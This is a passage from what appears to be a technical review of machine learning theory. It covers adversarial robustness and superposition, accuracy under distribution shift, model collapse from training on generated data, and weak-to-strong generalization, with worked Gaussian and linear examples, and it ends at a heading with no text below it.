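Both mechanisms let an attacker add up many small effects. In the Tsipras model, each weak feature is real evidence about the label. In the superposition models, an attacker can use features that are irrelevant to the class but overlap with relevant ones. Either mechanism can produce adversarial examples without the other in toy models. The Tsipras theorem applies to every classifier, including one with unlimited room for separate features, while the attacks in Stevinson and colleagues' model disappear when the network has enough dimensions. The remaining question is how much each mechanism contributes in real networks.

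The experiment with altered labels supports the idea of fragile features, but Gorton and Lewis suggest instead that an attack activates interfering combinations of useful features, from which another network can learn. To test this, researchers could compare attacks that exploit one network's arrangement of features with attacks that exploit patterns in the data. Only the second kind should produce images that reliably train a network with a different arrangement to classify ordinary images.

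*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition before and after networks became robust, and found that adversarial training does not always reduce it. The effect depended on how difficult the task was relative to the network's capacity. This is evidence against the simplest version of the superposition account, though sparse autoencoders measure superposition only indirectly.

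The two mechanisms may also be connected. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained the 100-feature toy model on 30 features with large values and 70 with small ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 small features, which reduced superposition. However, the large features were 30 times the size of the small ones, and the attacks were several times larger than the maximum value of a small feature. Ignoring the small features therefore added little error, and the data largely determined the result. The model also reconstructs its inputs instead of predicting labels, so the experiment does not show that networks discard features that are useful for classification.

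The explanations differ on whether widening the network would recover the accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. A wider network should recover some of it if the loss occurs because reducing superposition leaves room for fewer features, but will not if the loss occurs because a robust classifier must ignore fragile evidence. A test would have to increase width while keeping the training data fixed and training each network long enough to use its extra capacity. Robust CIFAR-10 networks have improved since 2018, but researchers increased both network size and the amount of training data, so the improvement does not show which explanation is correct.

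## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new kinds of data?

Test data can differ from training data even when no attacker has altered it. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a satellite may photograph the same city ten years later. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. It usually lowers accuracy, but Miller and colleagues found that the drop is often predictable.

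### A line through thousands of models

They tested each model on new data similar to its training data and on shifted data. They applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ, to both accuracies and plotted one against the other. For example, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these axes, the models often lay close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on shifted data that the line explains.

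| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
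| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

When accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 was plotted against accuracy on familiar data, nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Using less training data, stopping early or changing the regularization changed the models' accuracy but kept them on that line.

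Older theorems only limit the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new kinds of data, using a distance between the two distributions. They therefore make accuracy on new data predictable only when it is nearly the same as accuracy on familiar data. In these experiments, the two often differed substantially, yet accuracy on familiar data still predicted accuracy on new data.

### Why a Gaussian model gives a line

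Miller and colleagues explain the line with the two-cloud mixture from the first section, x = yμ + σz, in which a linear classifier has accuracy Φ(w·μ/(σ‖w‖)). The shift changes the class mean from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise from σ to γσ. Substituting these into the accuracy formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) cos θ,

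where θ is the angle between w and Δ. If Δ is independent of w, cos θ has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In high dimension the last term almost vanishes, leaving a line with slope α/γ. The slope depends only on the data, so a better training method moves a classifier along the line.

If the slope is 0.8, an original accuracy of 95%, which is 1.645 on the transformed scale, becomes 0.8 × 1.645 = 1.316, or 90.6% accuracy on the shifted data. An original accuracy of 99% becomes 96.9%. Cutting the original error fivefold, from 5% to 1%, therefore cuts the error on the shifted data only threefold, from 9.4% to 3.1%. With d = 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10), β = σ and γ = 1, the random direction typically changes the 90.6% by 0.3 percentage points.

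The model leaves out the offset that Miller and colleagues allow for real datasets. Its line has none because, in the model, a classifier that guesses at random on the original data also does so on the shifted data. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in simulations.

### What should break the line

The derivation assumes the noise keeps the same shape and changes only in size. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the positive class, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 97.7% accurate. If the shift adds noise of variance 1 to both features, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 92.1% and the second's to 57.9%. If the added noise instead has the same covariance as the original noise, both fall to 92.1%.

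Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. The line's R² was only 0.44 when they added noise that was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise had the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images. This is good evidence that covariance matters, but covariance does not explain every case. Artificial fog is also not just a rescaling of the original noise, yet it gave an almost perfect line, and Miller and colleagues say a full theory should explain the difference.

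A classifier should also depart from the line if it contains information about Δ, which it could get from pretraining on other data. This may be why pretrained models followed a different line on the wildlife photographs. ImageNet has more varied viewpoints, which may prepare a model for new camera positions. But on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, fine-tuned models stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch.

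The model does not specifically explain the results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced but did not eliminate the variation between models.

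### Features that stop predicting the label

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on images of cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, which learns to label any animal on grass a cow.

Classifiers trained on the same data tend to rely on a spurious feature in the same way, so a shift that reverses that feature is not independent of the classifier. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both have mean 1 in the positive class, mean −1 in the negative class and variance 1. The classifier gives the core feature a weight of 1. The table shows its accuracy when the shift halves the spurious feature's means or reverses their signs.

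| Weight on spurious feature | Original data | Means halved | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

When the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses, the classifier with the highest accuracy on the original data has the lowest accuracy on the shifted data. If the correlation only weakens, using the feature still helps, so a benchmark with that kind of shift would make reliance on the feature look harmless.

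Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks fail to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal this, and show that when these conditions hold, accuracy on familiar and new data no longer falls along a straight line. Most of the datasets they examined still had the line. On this view, a straight line may mean that the test was too easy rather than that the models are robust. However, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports several datasets where higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data.

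### Label noise and the wrong line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that when spurious features are combined with wrong training labels, higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 5, and the digit's colour was partly correlated with the label. The networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate when the colours changed. With more wrong labels, this relationship reversed.

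A second experiment used about 400 networks and satellite images in which the region matched the type of object 90% of the time. Changing one ingredient at a time gave these results:

| Wrong labels | Region predicts object | Networks fit all labels | Correlation between accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | negative |
| no | yes | yes | positive |
| yes | yes | no | positive, but weaker |
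| yes | no | yes | almost zero |

The reversal therefore needed wrong labels, a spurious feature and enough training to memorize the wrong labels.

Their linear theory divides the features into signal features, which determine the true label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The signal features cannot account for a wrong label, so a classifier that memorizes wrong labels has to put weight on nuisance features. The shift changes only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier gives k of them weights of size between τ and M, and the shift moves them against those weights by an average of g. The classifier's score for a positive example then falls by at least kτg on average. If the score was originally m, which is less than kτg, the classifier gets the shifted example wrong with probability at least

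1 − exp(−(kτg − m)²/(2kM²s²)),

where s measures the random variation in each feature's shift.

For example, if a model has 100 nuisance weights of size 0.05 and each nuisance feature shifts by 0.25 against its weight, the score falls by 1.25. More training data can make this worse, because the model has more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with 300 features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

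In these simulations, however, Sanyal and colleagues chose each shift after training, moving every nuisance feature against the sign of the classifier's weight on it. If the 100 shifts in the example had random signs instead, the score would typically change by only 0.125 and be as likely to rise as to fall. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a slight alignment between the shift and the weights is enough for their result. But in their simulations the reversal faded as the shift became perpendicular to the weights, and a random direction in 299 dimensions is usually within 7 degrees of perpendicular. The theory shows that an aligned shift can cause a reversal, but the satellite experiment is better evidence that reversals can happen without a shift designed for each classifier.

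### Subsets hidden by averaging

Accuracy on familiar data can correlate positively with accuracy on a whole new test set, yet negatively with accuracy on most of its images. Suppose the model that does better on familiar data is 3 percentage points less accurate than another model on 77% of the new images and 20 points more accurate on the rest. It is still 2.3 points more accurate overall.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such subsets (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimizer to select test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

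| Task | Shifted test examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues measured these correlations on models they had not used to select the subset. The X-ray result held when the two groups of models had different architectures, though the correlation was weaker. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified.

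The search shows that the shifted data is far from uniform, but not that a real hospital would encounter such a subset. One type of pleural condition was only somewhat more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), so the subset does not correspond to one easily recognizable group of patients. Wrong test labels could also contribute, because better models disagree with them more often. The result for the most misclassified images makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

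### Language models

A language model's loss on one dataset similarly predicts its loss on another. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models on general text and on tasks such as answering science questions. Once the lowest achievable loss is subtracted from each, the loss on one dataset was roughly a power of the loss on another. Changing the pretraining data moved this curve substantially, but changing the model's size had almost no effect, and replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, had little. The Gaussian line likewise depends on the data and not the classifier. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that loss on familiar text predicted loss on unfamiliar data better than measures of the models' internal geometry did.

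Accuracy after fine-tuning is less regular. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from a dataset called SNLI. The largest versions of two models, OPT and OLMo2, had similar accuracy on SNLI, but each did much better than the other on one of these two shifted test sets:

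| Model | SNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

Boglioni and colleagues followed each model during fine-tuning and removed the part of its accuracy on shifted test sets that its ordinary accuracy predicted. What remained was correlated between test sets, positively or negatively depending on the model. The Gaussian model also predicts this, because unrelated shifts have unrelated directions Δ. But it implies that these deviations should be small in high dimension, and a gap of 20 points is not small on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

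A severe shift can also erase accuracy differences between models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on questions altered at five levels of severity. The models ranked in the same order at each of the first four levels. At the fifth, which included questions with impossible premises, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini both scored 41%, although they had scored 89% and 72% on the original questions.

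### Shifts that depend on the classifier

The Gaussian line requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, but an adversary chooses the shift to exploit the classifier. In the earlier example with slope 0.8, a random shift barely changed the accuracy of 90.6%. If an adversary points Δ directly against w, cos θ becomes −1 and accuracy falls to 62.4%. Even partial knowledge of the classifier could let an adversary reach cos θ = −0.3, where accuracy is 84.5%. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions would almost never be that far from perpendicular to w. Adversarial perturbations go further, because the adversary chooses a separate change for each input.

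Even without an attacker, deploying a classifier can cause a shift that depends on the classifier. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will become seriously ill, and treats those with high scores. If the treatment works, fewer of these patients become ill, so the features that raised their scores predict illness less well than before. A spam filter has a similar effect when senders learn which words it blocks and stop using them. A line fitted to earlier shifts, which did not depend on the classifier, gives little reason to expect the accuracy it predicts after deployment.

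*Rural Readiness* (2026) notes that if a new distribution can be arbitrary and the learner has no data from it, a useful error guarantee is not always possible. The paper instead aims for an error close to that of classifiers that perform reasonably well on every distribution in the training data.

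## Does training on generated data ruin later models?

Language models learn largely from web text, and a growing share of that text comes from other language models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", a process that occurs when each new model trains on the output of the previous one. In its account, models first lose rare events and eventually produce a narrow range of outputs that hardly resemble the original data. The paper's evidence is a theorem about Gaussians and an experiment with a small language model.

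### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

Suppose we fit a Gaussian to n real data points, draw n new points from it, discard the old points, fit a new Gaussian to the new points, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the observed points as probable as possible, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample mean. The points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this variance is too small by an average factor of 1 − 1/n. Each round treats the previous fit as the truth, so the errors compound. After m rounds, the expected variance is

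(1 − 1/n)^m σ².

With n = 100, 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500.

Shumailov and colleagues' theorem uses a variance estimate that divides by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round, yet the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. With n = 100, half of all runs have less than about 36% of their original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance also goes to zero for a mixture of two Gaussians.

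The theorem also states that the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes from random drift in the mean, not from the loss of rare events. If we divide by n − 1 when estimating the variance, the mean's expected squared displacement after m rounds is mσ²/n. If we divide by n, as in the maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance shrinks fast enough to keep this expected value below σ². The variance is lost with either divisor, but the unlimited drift occurs only with n − 1.

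Collapse takes longer with more data. With a million points per round, 100 rounds remove only 0.01% of the expected variance. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, find the same rate in a simple language model that predicts the next token by counting. For any context with n training examples, the probability that two random predictions differ is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/n on average each round. Even in a huge dataset, n can be small for some contexts. Rare tokens disappear sooner. A token expected to appear once in n examples has about a 37% chance of not appearing, and if it doesn't appear, no later model in the chain can produce it.

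### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They then used the model to generate a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set, and trained the next model on these continuations. Performance got worse over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

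The experiment matches the Gaussian theory only partly. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, which is consistent with the theory, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the paper, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of sampling at random. This removes rare text in every round, even without the sampling error that causes the Gaussian result.

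Shumailov and colleagues warned against "indiscriminate" use of generated data and recommended preserving access to human data. Press coverage was more alarming. Gizmodo's *AI learning from its own nonsense might just self destruct experts warn* reported that models could turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish over just a few generations". Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* said that unchecked training on synthetic content could be disastrous. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible.

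### Keeping the earlier data

The theorem assumes that each generation trains only on the latest model's output. Shumailov and colleagues' general framework allows a mixture of original, previous and new data, but their theorems cover only the case with no original or previous data. In practice, older web data remains available after a model is trained, and developers have been using more data over time. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

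*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this "replacement" of data with "accumulation", in which each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models have generated. It uses a Gaussian linear model, which *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes as a common framework for studying collapse. The first student is the least-squares student from the double descent example, with T training examples and d features. It labels the same inputs for the next student, with fresh noise of variance σ² added to the labels.

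Let ŵₖ be the weights in round k, and let eₖ be the error that the fresh noise in that round would cause if its labels were the only ones. Under replacement,

ŵₖ = ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the test error (excluding the unavoidable σ²) is k times the error of the first student, which the double descent formula gives as σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under accumulation, the new labels are only a fraction 1/k of the data, so

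ŵₖ = ŵₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

The test error is then the first student's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k². This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation also gives later students more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a third policy. In round k, the student trains on k batches, as under accumulation, but the latest model generates all of them. The test error then grows logarithmically with k. The table shows the errors for T = 100 and d = 50.

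| Round | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02σ² | 1.02σ² | 1.02σ² |
| 10 | 10.2σ² | 2.99σ² | 1.58σ² |
| 100 | 102σ² | 5.29σ² | 1.67σ² |

More data slows the growth of the error, but in this comparison only keeping the old data stops it.

In this regression, only the labels are synthetic. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, return to the original problem of refitting a Gaussian and let the data accumulate. In one dimension, the expected variance approaches

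σ² sin(π/√n)/(π/√n).

If each round's generated data is added to the earlier data, the expected variance after infinitely many rounds is the original variance σ² times the product of the factors 1 − 1/(nt²) for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With n = 100 samples per round, this is 98.4% of σ². If each round's data instead replaces the earlier data, and the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, every round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n.

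The mathematics of collapse was therefore correct, but the alarming forecasts applied it where its main assumption, that each generation discards the earlier data, was false. Changing that assumption reversed the prediction, even though the data were still Gaussian and the learner was just as simple. A more realistic model of language would not have corrected the mistake, because Seddik and colleagues' token model also collapses under the same assumption.

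### Tests on text, molecules and images

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two policies on neural networks. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, then had each model write a new dataset of the same size. Test loss rose for every architecture and model size when the new data replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when the new data was added to the old. When they replaced the data but let the synthetic dataset grow, performance still got worse, though more slowly, as the linear model predicts. Under replacement, loss rose faster when sampling favoured likely tokens more strongly, which suggests that beam search contributed to the decline of OPT-125m. The stories treated as real data in these experiments were also machine-written, and much less varied than web text.

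The other experiments agreed less closely with the linear theory. Diffusion models that generate 3D shapes of drug molecules got much worse in the first round of replacement and then hardly changed, whereas the linear model predicts that error grows steadily. Under accumulation, their loss stayed roughly constant. For models of human faces, replacement eventually reduced the output to a single kind of face. Accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it within the experiment. Faces generated under accumulation still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

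Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters on a set of instructions and responses. They also tested letting data accumulate but training each model on a random sample of fixed size, as might happen if the supply of text outgrew the available computing power. The test loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. In other experiments, a little synthetic data helped when real data was scarce, but any amount hurt when real data was plentiful.

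### When accumulation is unnecessary or not enough

Replacement does not have to cause unlimited error if the datasets grow fast enough. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, study this for the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. If the first dataset has n points and later ones have n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected squared error after many rounds is

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …

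If the datasets grow in proportion to the round number, the sum is infinite. It is finite if they grow as a slightly higher power of the round number. Doubling the dataset every round gives a total of 2/n, but makes the twentieth synthetic dataset about a million times the size of the original. Biased estimates require even faster growth. Earlier results for Gaussians and linear regression concerned averages. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) strengthens them by proving that almost every individual run collapses unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data remains available.

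Other work extends the accumulation result beyond Gaussians. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the factor π²/6 applies beyond linear regression. The result holds for a fixed number of rounds as the sample size goes to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove a finite-sample bound for distributions that depend smoothly on their parameters. Maximum likelihood estimates from accumulating data stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per round only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

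Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks approximately satisfy most of their assumptions. One assumption is doubtful, however. It requires every small change in the parameters to change the distribution, but many parameter settings of a network compute the same function. They also show that keeping the real data in the training set does not always prevent collapse, by constructing families of distributions that violate the assumptions and collapse anyway. In one construction, the first model is an excellent approximation of the real data, but the second has a substantial chance of being a bad one.

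Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about regression. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they find that as little as one synthetic example per thousand can stop larger datasets from improving performance. This happens because their synthetic labels follow a different rule from the real ones, and more data does not average the difference away. But the effect can be tiny. If a fraction f of the labels follows the wrong rule and the inputs have the same distribution, ordinary least squares with unlimited data has an error equal to f² times the error of the wrong rule. With one synthetic example per thousand, the error is a millionth of the wrong rule's error.

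### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether such a small effect counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three are based on test loss and require a catastrophic increase, any increase, or growth without limit. Four are based on what the model generates: its variance goes to zero, it loses or merges whole categories, it loses rare cases, or it produces examples unlike any real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly additional data reduces the error.

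Researchers can therefore disagree about the same result. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped increasing.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on accumulating data to avoid catastrophic or unlimited increases in loss. They also expect these models to lose some rare data and categories, but say nobody knows how much or how quickly. Several of them worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment is not independent, but the missing glasses in the face experiment support their concern about rare data. Average test loss can hide such changes because rare cases contribute little to it.

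### Generated data in current training

By 2026, developers were deliberately training on generated data. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that many frontier labs have built internal synthetic datasets, such as collections of worked reasoning, and that many recent major models trained on text rephrased by other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping real human data in the training data as the standard protection against collapse.

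*It's All Training* also shows that a model can learn well from synthetic text alone. Smaller models generated its dataset of almost 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this dataset scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents, even after those models received extra training in answering questions. The design of the generator can add something useful, as it did with the generated images that improved adversarial robustness.

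When the developers simply prompted one large model for questions, it produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so they instead chose the type, difficulty, language and style of each question at random. The loss of variety that theorists associate with many generations can appear in the first generation, for reasons unrelated to sampling error.

The generators of this dataset worked from human-written articles and ran only once, so the dataset does not test repeated training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses groups of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data comes from a stable source. Outsiders cannot check whether frontier training meets this condition, because the labs have not published their synthetic datasets.

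## Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model well?

In the experiments on repeated training, each model learned from a predecessor of about the same ability, but generated labels can also come from a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weak model. They studied this as a small-scale version of the AI alignment problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

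### The 2023 experiments

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements about which answers are better. This works badly when people cannot tell, for example because a model has written a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small language model and proceeded in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model (the supervisor) on correct labels and had it label new examples.
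2. They fine-tuned a large model (the student) on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to measure the best performance they could expect from the student.

The "performance gap recovered" is the student's improvement over the supervisor, divided by the improvement that correct labels would have given. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student is 75% accurate, and the same model trained on correct labels is 90% accurate, the student has recovered 50% of the gap.

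The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed by up to a factor of ten million in pretraining compute. Ordinary fine-tuning gave these results:

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% with the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
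| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues improved on these figures, but no method worked for every task. On the language benchmarks, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the supervisor. With this term, the largest student trained by the smallest supervisor recovered a median of nearly 80% of the gap, up from about 25%. For chess, they got better results by training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before.

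OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported that a model at the level of GPT-2 could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", with performance close to GPT-3.5. This fairly describes the results on language benchmarks when training included the confidence term. But the student recovered the least of the performance gap when predicting preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

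Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can surpass its supervisor because pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task to perform. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a 60% accurate student could reach 75% accuracy by learning from a 70% accurate supervisor, and approaches the question through differences in the two models' knowledge, which linear models make precise.

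### Blind spots in a linear model

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as ridge regression on features fixed by pretraining. The supervisor and the student have different features, so each can express some patterns that the other cannot.

Suppose the inputs vary along three independent directions, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with variance 1. The supervisor's features cover directions 1 and 2, and the student's cover 1 and 3. The correct label is 3z₁ + z₃. The supervisor cannot represent z₃, and it has wrongly learned to use z₂, perhaps because z₂ happened to correlate with the labels in a small training set. It predicts 3z₁ + 2z₂, with a mean squared error of 2² + 1² = 5.

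The student fits many of these predictions using only z₁ and z₃. It cannot represent the 2z₂ term, which acts as random noise and averages out. The supervisor's labels don't depend on z₃, so the student gives it no weight. The student therefore predicts 3z₁, with a squared error of 1. It would have had no error if trained on correct labels.

How much the student gains depends on where the supervisor's errors lie:

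| Correct label | Supervisor predicts | Student covers | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3z₁ + z₃ | 3z₁ + 2z₂ | 1 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 3z₁ + 2z₃ | 3z₁ + z₂ | 1 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 3z₁ + z₃ | 3z₁ + 2z₂ | 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The last student has the best features and learns the least from its supervisor, because it can copy the error along direction 2.

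Xue and colleagues prove a general formula for the loss from a supervisor's blind spots. Let y be the list of correct labels for the student's n training inputs. Let P_w be the matrix that keeps the part of y that the weak model can express with its well-estimated, typically high-variance features, and let P_s do the same for the strong model. The mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those it would have made after training on correct labels is approximately

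(1/n) ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖².

Here (I − P_w)y is what the supervisor misses, and P_s keeps the part of it that the student could have learned. In the first row of the table, this part is z₃, which gives the student's error of 1.

The theorem assumes that the supervisor has enough data to fit its main features accurately, so it does not cover errors caused by a small training set. The supervisor can still make errors that the student does not copy if one of the supervisor's features mixes the label with something irrelevant. In a Gaussian example from Xue and colleagues, the label y has variance 1, and the supervisor's only useful feature is √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is independent noise. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.4. The student has a feature equal to y and no feature related to ζ, so it predicts 0.6y on new data, with a squared error of 0.16.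 This holds even though the student uses many weak noise features to fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly, which is called benign overfitting. If only the sign of the prediction matters, the supervisor is wrong 22% of the time and the student is never wrong.

### Predicting the student's error without labels

In practice, nobody would have the correct labels y for a task that people cannot judge. Xue and colleagues therefore use the largest value that ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖ can take for any y of length 1. This number depends only on the two models' features. They tested it on eight datasets by keeping the student fixed and changing the supervisor:

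| Student | Supervisors | Datasets | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | 3 on molecular properties | a linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | 2 on ethical judgements | a linear layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | 3 on science questions, reviews and reading | the whole model |

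The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three setups. It also predicted that error better than model size did. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, size predicted the error poorly, but the measure still correlated strongly with it.

The Qwen result is the most surprising, because the theory assumes fixed features and fine-tuning the whole model changes them. However, Xue and colleagues had to choose which features to use, which directions to count as important, and how strong the effective penalty was. For Qwen-7B, they first tried the last layer alone, got worse results, and then used activity from all the layers. Some of the agreement could come from these choices. The tests also show only that the measure can rank supervisors for a given student, not that it can predict the student's accuracy.

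### Learning from a supervisor that is barely better than chance

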